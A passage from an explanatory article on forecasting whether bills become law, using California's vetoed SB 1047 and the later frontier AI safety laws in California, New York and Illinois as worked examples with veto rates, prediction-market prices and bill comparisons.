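But the stages usually share causes. A company's lobbying campaign, for instance, may reach both chambers and the governor. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the main companies stay neutral, in which case the bill has a 95% chance at each stage. If they fight it, the chance at each stage is 65%. The average at each stage is still 80%, but the bill's chance of becoming law is now

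0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.65³ = 0.566

The chain formula gives the same answer when it uses the right conditional probabilities. A bill that passes the first chamber is more likely to be one the companies are leaving alone. That raises its chance in the second chamber from 80% to about 83%, and its chance with the governor, after passing both chambers, to about 85%. Multiplying 0.80, 0.828 and 0.854 gives 0.566.

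Bills that pass one stage easily can also be less likely to pass the next. Legislators may vote for a popular bill because they expect the governor to veto it, so that they get the credit and the governor takes the blame. With three stages at 80% each, the chance of passing all three could be anywhere from 40%, if every failed bill fails at only one stage, to 80%, if the same bills fail at all of them. A forecaster who knows only the three separate figures can't narrow that range.

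### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking a forecast into many stages can make the estimated probability far too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

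The reasoning behind the 2% estimate had a clear weakness, although one surprising result can't prove the estimate wrong. A candidate who had survived five of the six stages would have been much stronger than Trump looked in August 2015, so 50% was probably too low for the last stage. People are also reluctant to give any single stage a probability above about 90%, even when nearly everyone gets through it. A long list of required steps also tends to leave out other routes to the same result, such as a bill's text becoming law inside a larger package.

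A forecaster who is slightly too cautious about each stage of a California bill's passage can greatly underestimate its chance of becoming law. A bill may have to get through eight stages: two committees and a floor vote in each chamber, a vote on amendments and the governor's decision. A forecaster who cautiously gives each stage an 80% chance ends up with 17% overall. About 40% of the bills from 2023–24 became law, or an average of 89% per stage. The difference between 80% and 89% would be hard to notice at any one stage, but over eight stages it cuts the estimate by more than half.

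The usual advice is to estimate the probability of each stage assuming the bill has made it that far, multiply these probabilities, and compare the result with a direct estimate, such as a base rate or a market price. If the product is 17% and the direct estimate is 40%, at least one of them is wrong, and the forecaster can look for a stage whose probability seems too low.

That comparison can also lower a forecast. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen. An advocate who thinks a bill is "likely" to pass may have forgotten the appropriations committee. Some low products are correct. The 1% for the AI export bill is plausible because it comes from one very unlikely stage, not from slightly cautious estimates at many stages. For most bills, a chain of three or four well-considered stages is probably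 safer than one of ten because it has fewer conditional probabilities to get wrong.

### Statistical models of bill passage

Several researchers have trained models to make these forecasts. Their results are hard to compare because the models predict different events, some of which are much easier to predict than others.

| Model | Data | Event predicted | Result | Result of a simple guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
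| Yano and colleagues | 51,762 US House bills, 1993–2011 | The bill survives committee | 9.6% of predictions wrong | 12.6% wrong, guessing that every bill dies |
| Nay | 68,863 bills in Congress, 2001–2015 | The bill becomes law | Brier score of 0.029 at introduction, 0.021 with the latest text | 0.035, using the chamber's past rate |
| Eidelman and colleagues | About 1 million state bills | The bill reaches the floor | 86% right at introduction, 94% with later events | 68% right, guessing the state's commoner outcome |
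| 535.fyi | About 935,000 snapshots of bills in Congress, 2007–2024 | Each stage, and the bill becoming law | Scores 9–13% better than the base rate for becoming law | The base rate |

Yano and colleagues gave each feature of a bill a weight, such as whether its sponsor belongs to the majority party, and added the weights into a score s. They then estimated the bill's probability of surviving committee as 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). They trained the model on bills from 1993 to 2008 and tested it on the next Congress. Facts about sponsors and committees reduced the error only from 12.6% to 11.8%, while adding the bills' text reduced it to 9.6%. The full model identified 314 of the 828 bills that survived committee in the test.

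Accuracy is a poor measure when nearly every bill fails. Nay pointed out that a model predicting failure every time would be right about 96% of the time but miss every new law. He therefore scored the predicted probabilities, and predicted the outcomes of each Congress's bills with models trained only on earlier Congresses. He trained one language model on the text of enacted bills and another on the text of failed ones, then measured how well each fitted every sentence of a new bill. He used Bayes' rule to combine these measurements with the past enactment rate into a probability of enactment. Other models also used facts about the sponsor, the committee and the timing.

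At introduction, Nay's combined model had an 85% chance of ranking a randomly chosen enacted bill above a randomly chosen failed one. With the latest text, this rose to 96%. Some of the improvement comes from the mere existence of a newer text, which is a sign that a bill is advancing because 87% of bills never get a second version.

Eidelman and colleagues built separate models for each chamber of each state legislature. At introduction, a bill's sponsors and committees were more useful for prediction than its subject. The useful predictors differed widely between states. Bipartisan support was among the five most important sponsor features in Missouri and Virginia but ranked below 200th in Minnesota and Wisconsin. They tested the models by repeatedly holding back a tenth of the bills, rather than by predicting later sessions from earlier ones, so real forecasts would probably be somewhat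 less accurate.

535.fyi trained its models on earlier Congresses and tested them on later ones. According to its *Track record* (2026), the Brier scores were 66–76% better than the base rate for how individual members would vote, but only 9–13% better for whether a bill would become law. Members' votes follow party and past behaviour, while a few leaders decide, often in private, which bills get a vote. As of June 2026, none of the site's live forecasts had resolved, so all these results come from tests on past data.

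Some bills also change completely after introduction. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, began as a short measure on housing taxes for members of the armed forces. Nay's model gave it a 23% chance of becoming law at introduction and 60% with its final text. The first figure was for a bill on a different subject, so it wasn't an early forecast of health reform. The same problem would arise if leaders inserted an AI provision late into an unrelated bill.

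Bills on new subjects are also hard to forecast because there are few similar laws to learn from. Before SB 53 passed in 2025, hardly any frontier model laws existed, so a forecasting model would have had to rely on the sponsor, the committee and wording borrowed from other subjects. The features that Yano, Nay and Eidelman and their colleagues list also leave out lobbying, public opinion and news coverage, all of which may matter more for a contested AI bill than for a typical one.

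For SB 1047, Eidelman and colleagues' approach would have started from 59%, the share of California bills in their data that reached the floor. SB 1047 did reach the floor, but their models predict only whether a bill will get that far, not whether a governor will sign it.

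## The governor's veto and the forecasts for SB 1047

Newsom vetoes about 15% of the bills he receives. While SB 1047 awaited his decision, the chance of a veto was near 50% on a prediction market, but one of the market's largest traders estimated it at about 80%. The gap came mostly from disagreement about which past bills SB 1047 resembled.

### What the bill required

The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more computing power than a threshold adapted from President Biden's executive order on AI. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification cost more than $10 million.

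A developer of such a model would have had to write a safety and security protocol, review it every year and publish a redacted copy. It would also have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as a biological attack, a mass-casualty event or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. According to Kohler, the developer would have had to check before release whether the model could enable such a harm, hire an outside auditor each year and be able to shut down every copy under its control. Other provisions would have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to verify some of their customers.

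Wiener made his biggest concessions in August, when the bill reached the Assembly's appropriations committee. The committee put it on the suspense file on 7 August and released it with amendments on 15 August, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The amended text followed on 19 August, and the Assembly amended it again on 22 August.

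Besides dropping the proposed regulator and the perjury penalty, the amendments replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty of reasonable care. Under this familiar standard from negligence law, a developer had to take sensible precautions but no longer had to give assurance that the result would be safe. The amendments also removed most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, though he could still ask a court to stop a developer that wasn't taking reasonable care.

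Many of these changes came from Anthropic, an AI developer that the bill would have regulated. The company had offered to support the bill if it was amended. In *AI #78*, Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with Anthropic's letter. By his count, Wiener fully granted three of the company's six major requests, mostly granted two and refused one, which was to drop the customer checks for computing clusters. Of the nine minor requests, Wiener granted five, partly granted three and refused one. Mowshowitz thought the amended bill would do less good than the earlier version but was more likely to pass.

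### Support, opposition and the votes

Anthropic then said the bill was good on balance, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post written for the bill's supporters. Elon Musk also backed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers who founded modern AI. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign it.

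Google, Meta, OpenAI and several industry associations opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI safety instead. Wiener told the California news organisation CalMatters (2024) that he agreed and probably wouldn't have written the bill if Congress had acted, but that Congress was paralysed. Several of California's Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Lofgren opposed it even though she acknowledged that the August amendments had improved it considerably.

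The votes show opposition growing as the bill advanced:

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
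| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the amended text | 30 | 9 |

The Senate is the clearest comparison because the same members voted twice. Only one senator opposed the bill in May, but nine did in August, even though the August text was weaker. The concessions evidently didn't offset three months of campaigning against the bill.

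The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16, according to the official count, but early reports gave different totals. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave 41 to 9, KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* gave 41 to 16, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave 49 to 15. Assembly members can add or change their votes after a roll call if the result stays the same, which probably explains the differences.

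### Forecasts from August to the veto

Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) opened on 6 August, when the bill still had to pass the Assembly's appropriations committee and the full Assembly. It drew 118 forecasters. The final crowd forecast was a 1% chance of enactment, but it dates from after the veto or very close to it, so it is almost no evidence of what people expected in August.

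The crowd's score is more informative. Metaculus' baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

Score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to the answer that turned out to be correct. A forecast of 50% scores 0, and complete confidence in the right answer scores 100. Metaculus averages the score over the time a question is open. The crowd's score on SB 1047 was 19.9, which corresponds to p = 57%. Over those eight weeks, then, the crowd typically gave the bill about a 43% chance of enactment.

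In early August, that 43% depended on both the legislature passing the bill and Newsom signing it. For example, an 85% chance of passage and a 50% chance that he would then sign it would give 0.85 × 0.5 = 42.5%.

Soon after the Assembly vote, traders on Manifold gave Newsom about a 50% chance of vetoing SB 1047. Other Manifold prices implied a chance of about 75%. They are from before the veto, but their exact date is unknown.

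| Date in 2024 | Forecast | Chance of becoming law | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August to 30 September | Metaculus, typical forecast inferred from its score | About 43% | 118 |
| Soon after 28 August | Manifold, veto market | About 50% | Unknown |
| Before 29 September, exact date unknown | Manifold, three possible actions: 77% veto, 17% signature, 6% law without signature | 23% | 35 |
| Before 29 September, exact date unknown | Manifold, separate veto market at 75% | 25% | Unknown |
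| Before 29 September, exact date unknown | Manifold, Mowshowitz's market | 26% | Unknown |
| Before 29 September, exact date unknown | Manifold, copy of the Metaculus question, signature only | 23% | 28 by the end |

The close agreement between the last four prices in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four came from one site, where the same people can trade in every market and each market's page shows links to the others. The copy of the Metaculus question required a signature, so it should have matched the 17% in the market on Newsom's three options, but it stood at 23%.

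Polymarket attracted far more money. Struct counts 519 traders and about $554,000 in trades, or roughly $1,070 per trader. The last trades it lists priced "yes" at 0.1 cents. These were almost certainly made after the veto, when people were closing their positions, so they don't show whether the real-money traders had expected the veto.

Newsom's remarks on 17 September may explain the higher Manifold prices. He told an audience that he hadn't made up his mind, according to *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024). Indecision alone shouldn't have moved the price much, since he decides on hundreds of bills in the last weeks of September. But he also warned of a "chilling effect" on AI development, his first clear public criticism of the bill. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that Newsom had clearly signalled a likely veto.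 The prices are undated, though, so it's unclear whether they came after the speech, how far it moved the market, or whether a veto already looked likely.

### The argument over a 15% base rate

While the market put the chance of a veto near 50%, some bettors argued about that estimate online. One asked why it was so high, given that Newsom vetoed only about 15% of bills and this one hadn't seemed especially controversial among California's legislators.

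Neel Nanda, an AI researcher with one of the largest positions against the bill, thought a 50% chance of a veto was much too low and suggested about 80%. He argued that Newsom would not want to anger the big technology companies or Pelosi, and had little to gain by signing. He also did not find the base rate persuasive for a bill this contentious.

Another trader broadly agreed with Nanda but put the chance of a veto at about 60%, and described much of their bet as an "emotional hedge". Someone who wants a bill to become law can bet on a veto so that they at least win some money if it happens. Without that motive, the trader would have bet the same way but with far less money. If few people are trading, a handful of such bets can push the market's probability of a veto above anyone's actual estimate.

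By Bayes' rule, moving from a 15% chance of a veto (odds of 15 to 85) to 50% requires evidence about 5.7 times as common among vetoed bills as among signed ones. Reaching 60% requires a factor of 8.5, and reaching 80% requires a factor of about 23. Nanda's 80% forecast therefore required much stronger evidence than the market's 50%, and whether it was justified depends on how unusual SB 1047 was.

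### Newsom's veto rate

The yearly figures come from Micheli (2025), in *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?*:

| Year | Bills received | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |

In September 2024, a forecaster could have used Newsom's first five years as governor, when he vetoed 619 of 4,518 bills, or 13.7%. California's average over 42 years was only somewhat higher, at 17.4% (Micheli 2025), although individual rates ranged from just over 1% under Jerry Brown to 35% under Arnold Schwarzenegger.

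Bills that reach the governor at the end of a session, as SB 1047 did, are vetoed slightly more often. CalMatters (2024) reported that Newsom vetoed 183 of the nearly 1,000 bills he acted on after the legislature adjourned that year, about 18%. Micheli counted 189 vetoes in total, so Newsom had vetoed only six of the 200 or so bills he acted on earlier. So 18% was a better starting point for a forecast than 15%, but still far below 50%.

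These averages hide large differences between kinds of bill. Capitol Weekly gave a breakdown by party for 2025, from which it follows that Newsom vetoed about 16% of the Senate bills that Democrats wrote and about 3% of those that Republicans wrote. He is a Democrat, so the result looks odd. But a Republican's bill has to win over a legislature that Democrats control before it reaches him, and the ones that manage it are mostly uncontroversial. (The 3% is also a single veto.)

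The veto rate that mattered for SB 1047 was the one for bills that powerful industries had fought. Neither Micheli nor CalMatters calculates it, though CalMatters lists opposition from powerful interests among Newsom's usual reasons for a veto. This rate could be high even if his overall rate is low. For example, if 5% of the bills he receives meet opposition this strong, and he vetoes half of those and about 13% of the rest, his overall rate is still about 15%.

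Another reason to distrust the 15% is that it covers only bills that reached the governor, and legislators often drop or rewrite a bill when they learn that he will veto it. Mowshowitz pointed out in August that SB 1047 probably wouldn't reach Newsom's desk if Newsom let it be known that he intended to veto it. Newsom said nothing, so legislators didn't get that warning. A contentious bill is more likely to be vetoed when the governor has kept silent about it than when his staff has already negotiated it.

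### The other evidence for a veto

In a statement before the August amendments, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". One trader believed she had never before publicly opposed a state bill by a California Democrat. If so, her opposition was striking, but forecasters had no earlier cases to show how a governor responds to it.

Pelosi's opposition overlapped with the industry's. She relied heavily on Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued publicly that the bill would stifle innovation, and Pelosi's statement repeated several of the companies' concerns. A forecaster who treated Pelosi and the companies as two independent reasons to expect a veto would count some of the same evidence twice. The Assembly also passed the bill despite both, so a forecaster who gave them great weight had to explain why Newsom would be easier to persuade than the legislators.

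The traders argued that a governor is more exposed than an Assembly member, because hardly anyone notices how one member votes, while a signature or veto is plainly Newsom's own decision. That explanation is plausible and would apply to any bill with rich opponents.

One trader also disputed that the bill had been uncontroversial in the legislature, counting seven Democrats who voted no in the Assembly and many others who didn't vote. FastDemocracy lists 15 members as not voting, which has the same effect as voting no because a bill needs a majority of all seats. In all, 31 members withheld their support. The trader guessed that few bills on Newsom's desk had drawn as many Democratic no votes but hadn't checked. The Democratic opposition weakened the case for using the ordinary veto rate, but it's unclear by how much without figures for other bills.

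Newsom's national ambitions were the weakest of the arguments, because they could explain either decision. A future presidential candidate needs donors and allies in the party, which favoured a veto. He also needs voters, and Mowshowitz noted that large majorities of Californians supported the bill. In 2025 CalMatters wondered whether Newsom would veto more bills as he turned to national politics, but his veto rate fell that year to 13.4%. Ambition may still have been a motive on one famous bill, but the fall suggests that it isn't a reason to raise the estimated chance of a veto for every bill.

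By early September, the evidence justified raising the probability of a veto well above 15%. The signs pointing to a veto were strong and partly independent, but none was decisive enough to make 50% look unreasonable. The case for 80% became much stronger after Newsom's own remarks.

### Why an override was never likely

The California legislature last overrode a governor's veto in 1979, according to CalMatters. Newsom vetoed 619 bills between 2019 and 2023, and the legislature overrode none of those vetoes. When an event has not happened in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb is that its probability is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. That gives an upper limit of about 0.5% for the chance of an override, and including earlier governors' vetoes would lower it further.

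To override the veto, supporters would have had to persuade six Assembly members who had just declined to back the bill to defy a governor of their own party, while keeping every existing yes vote. In the Senate they had only three votes to spare. Members who had voted yes to please the bill's author might well have hesitated to override Newsom, since he would decide on their own bills the following year. The legislature had adjourned on 31 August and never returned to vote on an override. FastDemocracy's last entry for the bill still lists the veto as awaiting consideration.

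### Newsom's reasons and what people made of them

Newsom's veto message criticised the bill as too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings or for important decisions.

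Many readers took the first complaint to mean that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too weak. Aaronson called this explanation "disingenuous" and claimed that neither side took it seriously. Mowshowitz argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered smaller models. Newsom had recently worried about harm to small developers, but he now faulted the bill for leaving them out. Mowshowitz thought lobbying, political calculation or a mistaken belief that the bill would do harm were more likely explanations.

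But the veto message was more coherent than its critics suggested. Within hours of the veto, traders on Manifold worked out that Newsom wanted rules that covered more models and fewer uses. That position is consistent if one believes the danger of an AI system depends on what people do with it. A small model that helps run a power grid would then deserve more attention than a large one that writes emails. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047* likewise quoted his complaint that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions as evidence that his real objection wasn't that the bill was too weak.

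Many of the bill's opponents thought it deserved a veto on its merits. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill would have hurt innovation without making anyone safer. He was especially concerned about open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Li feared that other developers wouldn't build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. Lofgren argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal requirements, that the bill's size thresholds had no scientific basis, and that defence against nuclear and biological weapons was a federal task.

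Supporters answered most of these objections. By August the shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model that its developer controlled, which addressed much of Li's concern. Mowshowitz accepted that federal action would be better but saw no sign of it. He also defended training cost and computing power as the best available way to pick out models that might be dangerous.

The deeper disagreement was whether governments can control AI by regulating its uses. Mowshowitz argued that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, banning that use would not stop a terrorist who had downloaded it, so developers had to take precautions before release. Opponents replied that developers can't foresee everything strangers will do with a general-purpose tool, and that holding them responsible would discourage open release altogether. The strength of either argument depends on how soon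 models become capable of serious harm, which nobody could demonstrate in 2024.

### Later vetoes of AI bills

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, which applied only to companies with revenue of at least $500 million, according to CalMatters. Like SB 1047, it left out small developers, so the focus on large developers can't have been an absolute obstacle for him. One difference was that his office had helped shape SB 53's final amendments, as the bill's co-sponsor Encode told CalMatters. That kind of involvement is probably a much better sign that a governor will sign a bill than a large majority in the legislature.

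Two bills on chatbots for children reached Newsom at about the same time. SB 243 would require companies to tell users they were talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users at risk of suicide. AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they could not foreseeably cause harm. The trade group CCIA dropped its opposition to SB 243 after late amendments but called AB 1064 an overbroad ban. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. These decisions fit the view that he responds to industry opposition, but AB 1064 was also the more drastic bill, and he might have vetoed it anyway.

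That year he also vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. But he signed some bills that businesses opposed. OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 53, and landlords, retailers and technology groups opposed AB 325, a bill on pricing algorithms.

SB 53, AB 325, AB 1064 and SB 7 provide a rough test of the traders' argument, since all four reached Newsom despite strong business opposition. He vetoed two, a rate of 50%, which is far above his average veto rate and close to the market price for SB 1047 in early September 2024. But with only four cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%, and these are well-known bills rather than a random sample.

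Newsom's 15% veto rate would have been a poor starting point for forecasting Virginia's HB 2094, because Newsom's own party writes almost all the bills he receives. HB 2094 would have regulated high-risk AI systems in much the same way as Colorado's 2024 act, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. Youngkin was a Republican, and Democrats held only narrow majorities in both chambers, so he had little reason to defer to the legislature and no reason to fear an override.

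A veto doesn't settle how the same governor will treat a second attempt. In 2025 Newsom vetoed six bills that he had rejected before, according to CalMatters. A sponsor who brings a bill back without addressing the governor's objection should expect much worse odds than average. SB 53, by contrast, came back with different contents, and Newsom's office was involved in the drafting.

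## Bills weakened on the way to passage

SB 53 had almost the same support in the California Senate as SB 1047. The final vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 for SB 1047 a year earlier. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, probably in large part because it demanded much less of AI developers. The odds of a signature alone would not have shown how much SB 53's supporters gave up to get it.

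### How a veto threat changes a bill

A governor can weaken a bill just by threatening to veto it. In the earlier example, the legislature wanted AI rules at 6 on a scale of 10, and the governor wanted 3 but would sign a bill at 5. Suppose he says he will veto anything above 4. If legislators believe him, they will weaken the bill to 4, because they prefer that to no law. He then gets a law closer to the one he wants, even if he was bluffing.

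The threat doesn't have to be very convincing. Suppose legislators value a law at 5 at 5 points, a law at 4 at 4 points, and no law at 0. They should then concede if they think there is more than a 20% chance that he means it.

On this account, vetoes happen mostly when legislators misjudge what the governor will accept, or when one side wants a public fight.

Bargaining also makes forecasts of a veto hard to judge. If a sponsor hears that a veto is 60% likely and weakens the bill in response, the governor may sign it. The forecast then looks wrong, although it may have been accurate at the time.

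### From SB 1047 to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he sought advice on regulating frontier models from a group of experts whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of the bill. The group published its final report in June 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. The law's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), endorse the group's principles and cite its report. Newsom could therefore sign SB 53 as the product of his own experts' advice, which made it easier to defend than a second attempt at SB 1047.

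The legislature did not follow all of the working group's advice. The group's final report recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but SB 53 does not require them. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals included both audits and a "kill switch". The working group's advice helps explain why SB 53 concentrates on transparency, but not why the audits were dropped. Bargaining with the companies or the governor's office is the more likely reason for that.

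The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and expensive modifications of them | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at any cost, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
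| Liability | A duty of reasonable care, and the attorney general could sue for damages | No duty of care, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties of limited size |
| Testing | Assess the model before release and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests | Publish a framework for assessing risks, and summarise the results at release |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
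| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | The ability to shut the model down, in place before training starts | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and contractors who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents |

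The most important change is probably the one to liability. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer had followed its own plan. Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for publishing nothing, misleading the public, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. A company that writes an undemanding framework and follows it may well comply. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in a finding that collective safety will depend partly on it.

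SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of training the model. For a newly trained model that cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, ten times SB 53's limit, and for a $1 billion model it would have been $100 million. However, SB 1047's percentage-based penalties would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53's penalties also apply when a required document is missing.

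SB 53 changed which incidents developers must report, as well as the deadlines for reporting them. SB 1047 would have required a report when someone stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore never have to report a theft under SB 53 that it would have had to report within three days under SB 1047.

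SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in some respects. It has no minimum training cost, so a low training cost doesn't exempt a model. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. People who mainly wanted companies to publish their safety plans got most of what they wanted a year late, but SB 53 was closer to a second defeat for those who wanted outside checks and legal responsibility for harm.

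### New York's negotiation after passage

In California, a governor has to get changes to a bill before the legislature passes it. New York's governor can also get them afterwards, through chapter amendments. As MultiState explains, the governor agrees to sign the bill as passed, and legislative leaders agree to introduce a second bill that amends it. The law's requirements can therefore still change after the governor signs it.

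New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, went through this process. Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B* reports that it passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22 on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it.

Hochul first proposed text that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, but the sponsors found it unacceptably weak, and neither side would move at first. MultiState reports that she threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't replace its whole text. She signed it on 19 December, after the two sides agreed on changes. She objected in a memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier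 AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The June text in the table comes from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, and the agreed text comes from the New York State Legislature.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, including some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones | Main duties for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and no separate rule for imitations |
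| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including thefts that raise the risk of critical harm | Within 72 hours, but thefts count only if they lead to death or injury |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division | A new office with power to write rules, funded by developers, with the attorney general still seeking penalties |
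| Start | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The sponsors won some things back in the New York deal. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred, while SB 53 gives them 15 days after discovering it. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while SB 53 only requires them to describe their approach. New York's new office has broader powers than its California counterpart. Large developers also can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, which neither the June text nor SB 53 required.

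The enacted law was much weaker than the bill Gounardes had passed in June. Both sides made concessions, but the result was far closer to Hochul's opening offer than to the June text. Even the 72-hour deadline, probably the sponsors' best-known success, covers fewer kinds of incident than it did in June. Gounardes called the law the strongest in the country, which in December 2025 was a fair claim about enacted state laws on frontier models.

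The legislature weakened the bill before Hochul did. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists annual audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions that the deal removed, but the June text contained neither. MultiState says that an earlier amendment had already removed both, and that Bores thought New York's labour law covered most of what the whistleblower section did. The bill lost its ban on unsafe releases later, in the talks with the governor. A forecast that covered only Hochul's decision would have missed the loss of the audits.

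The December agreement also depended on both chambers keeping their promise. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate passed the amendment on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after her first signature, so on paper the stronger law was apparently in force for eight days. A market on whether New York would ban unsafe releases might have had to resolve "yes" if it closed during that period.

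### Illinois restores the audits

Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this, so the Illinois law is an exception to the apparent trend, as of early 2026, of each frontier model law being weaker than the bills before it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

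The audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, and the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also requires an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. California's SB 53 already requires all of these, although Davis Wright Tremaine credits Illinois with going further. The audits are therefore the clearer advance.

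The Illinois law is weaker than SB 1047 would have been. Its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York's amended act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its audits may also be less demanding. SB 1047's auditors would have assessed whether a developer was meeting a duty of care, while an auditor who mainly checks that a company follows its own published plan can approve a poor plan.

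Bargaining theory suggests that the bills fared differently because Illinois legislators had little reason to give up the audits if Pritzker was willing to accept them. He had said publicly that he would sign the bill, according to anintent (2026), a website that cites NBC News. The website also reports that the bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Existing laws probably helped too, because Illinois could add one major duty to requirements that large developers already had to meet in California, which is easier to ask for than a whole new system. Hochul had used SB 53 to weaken a stronger bill, but in Illinois the California and New York laws seem to have served as a minimum.

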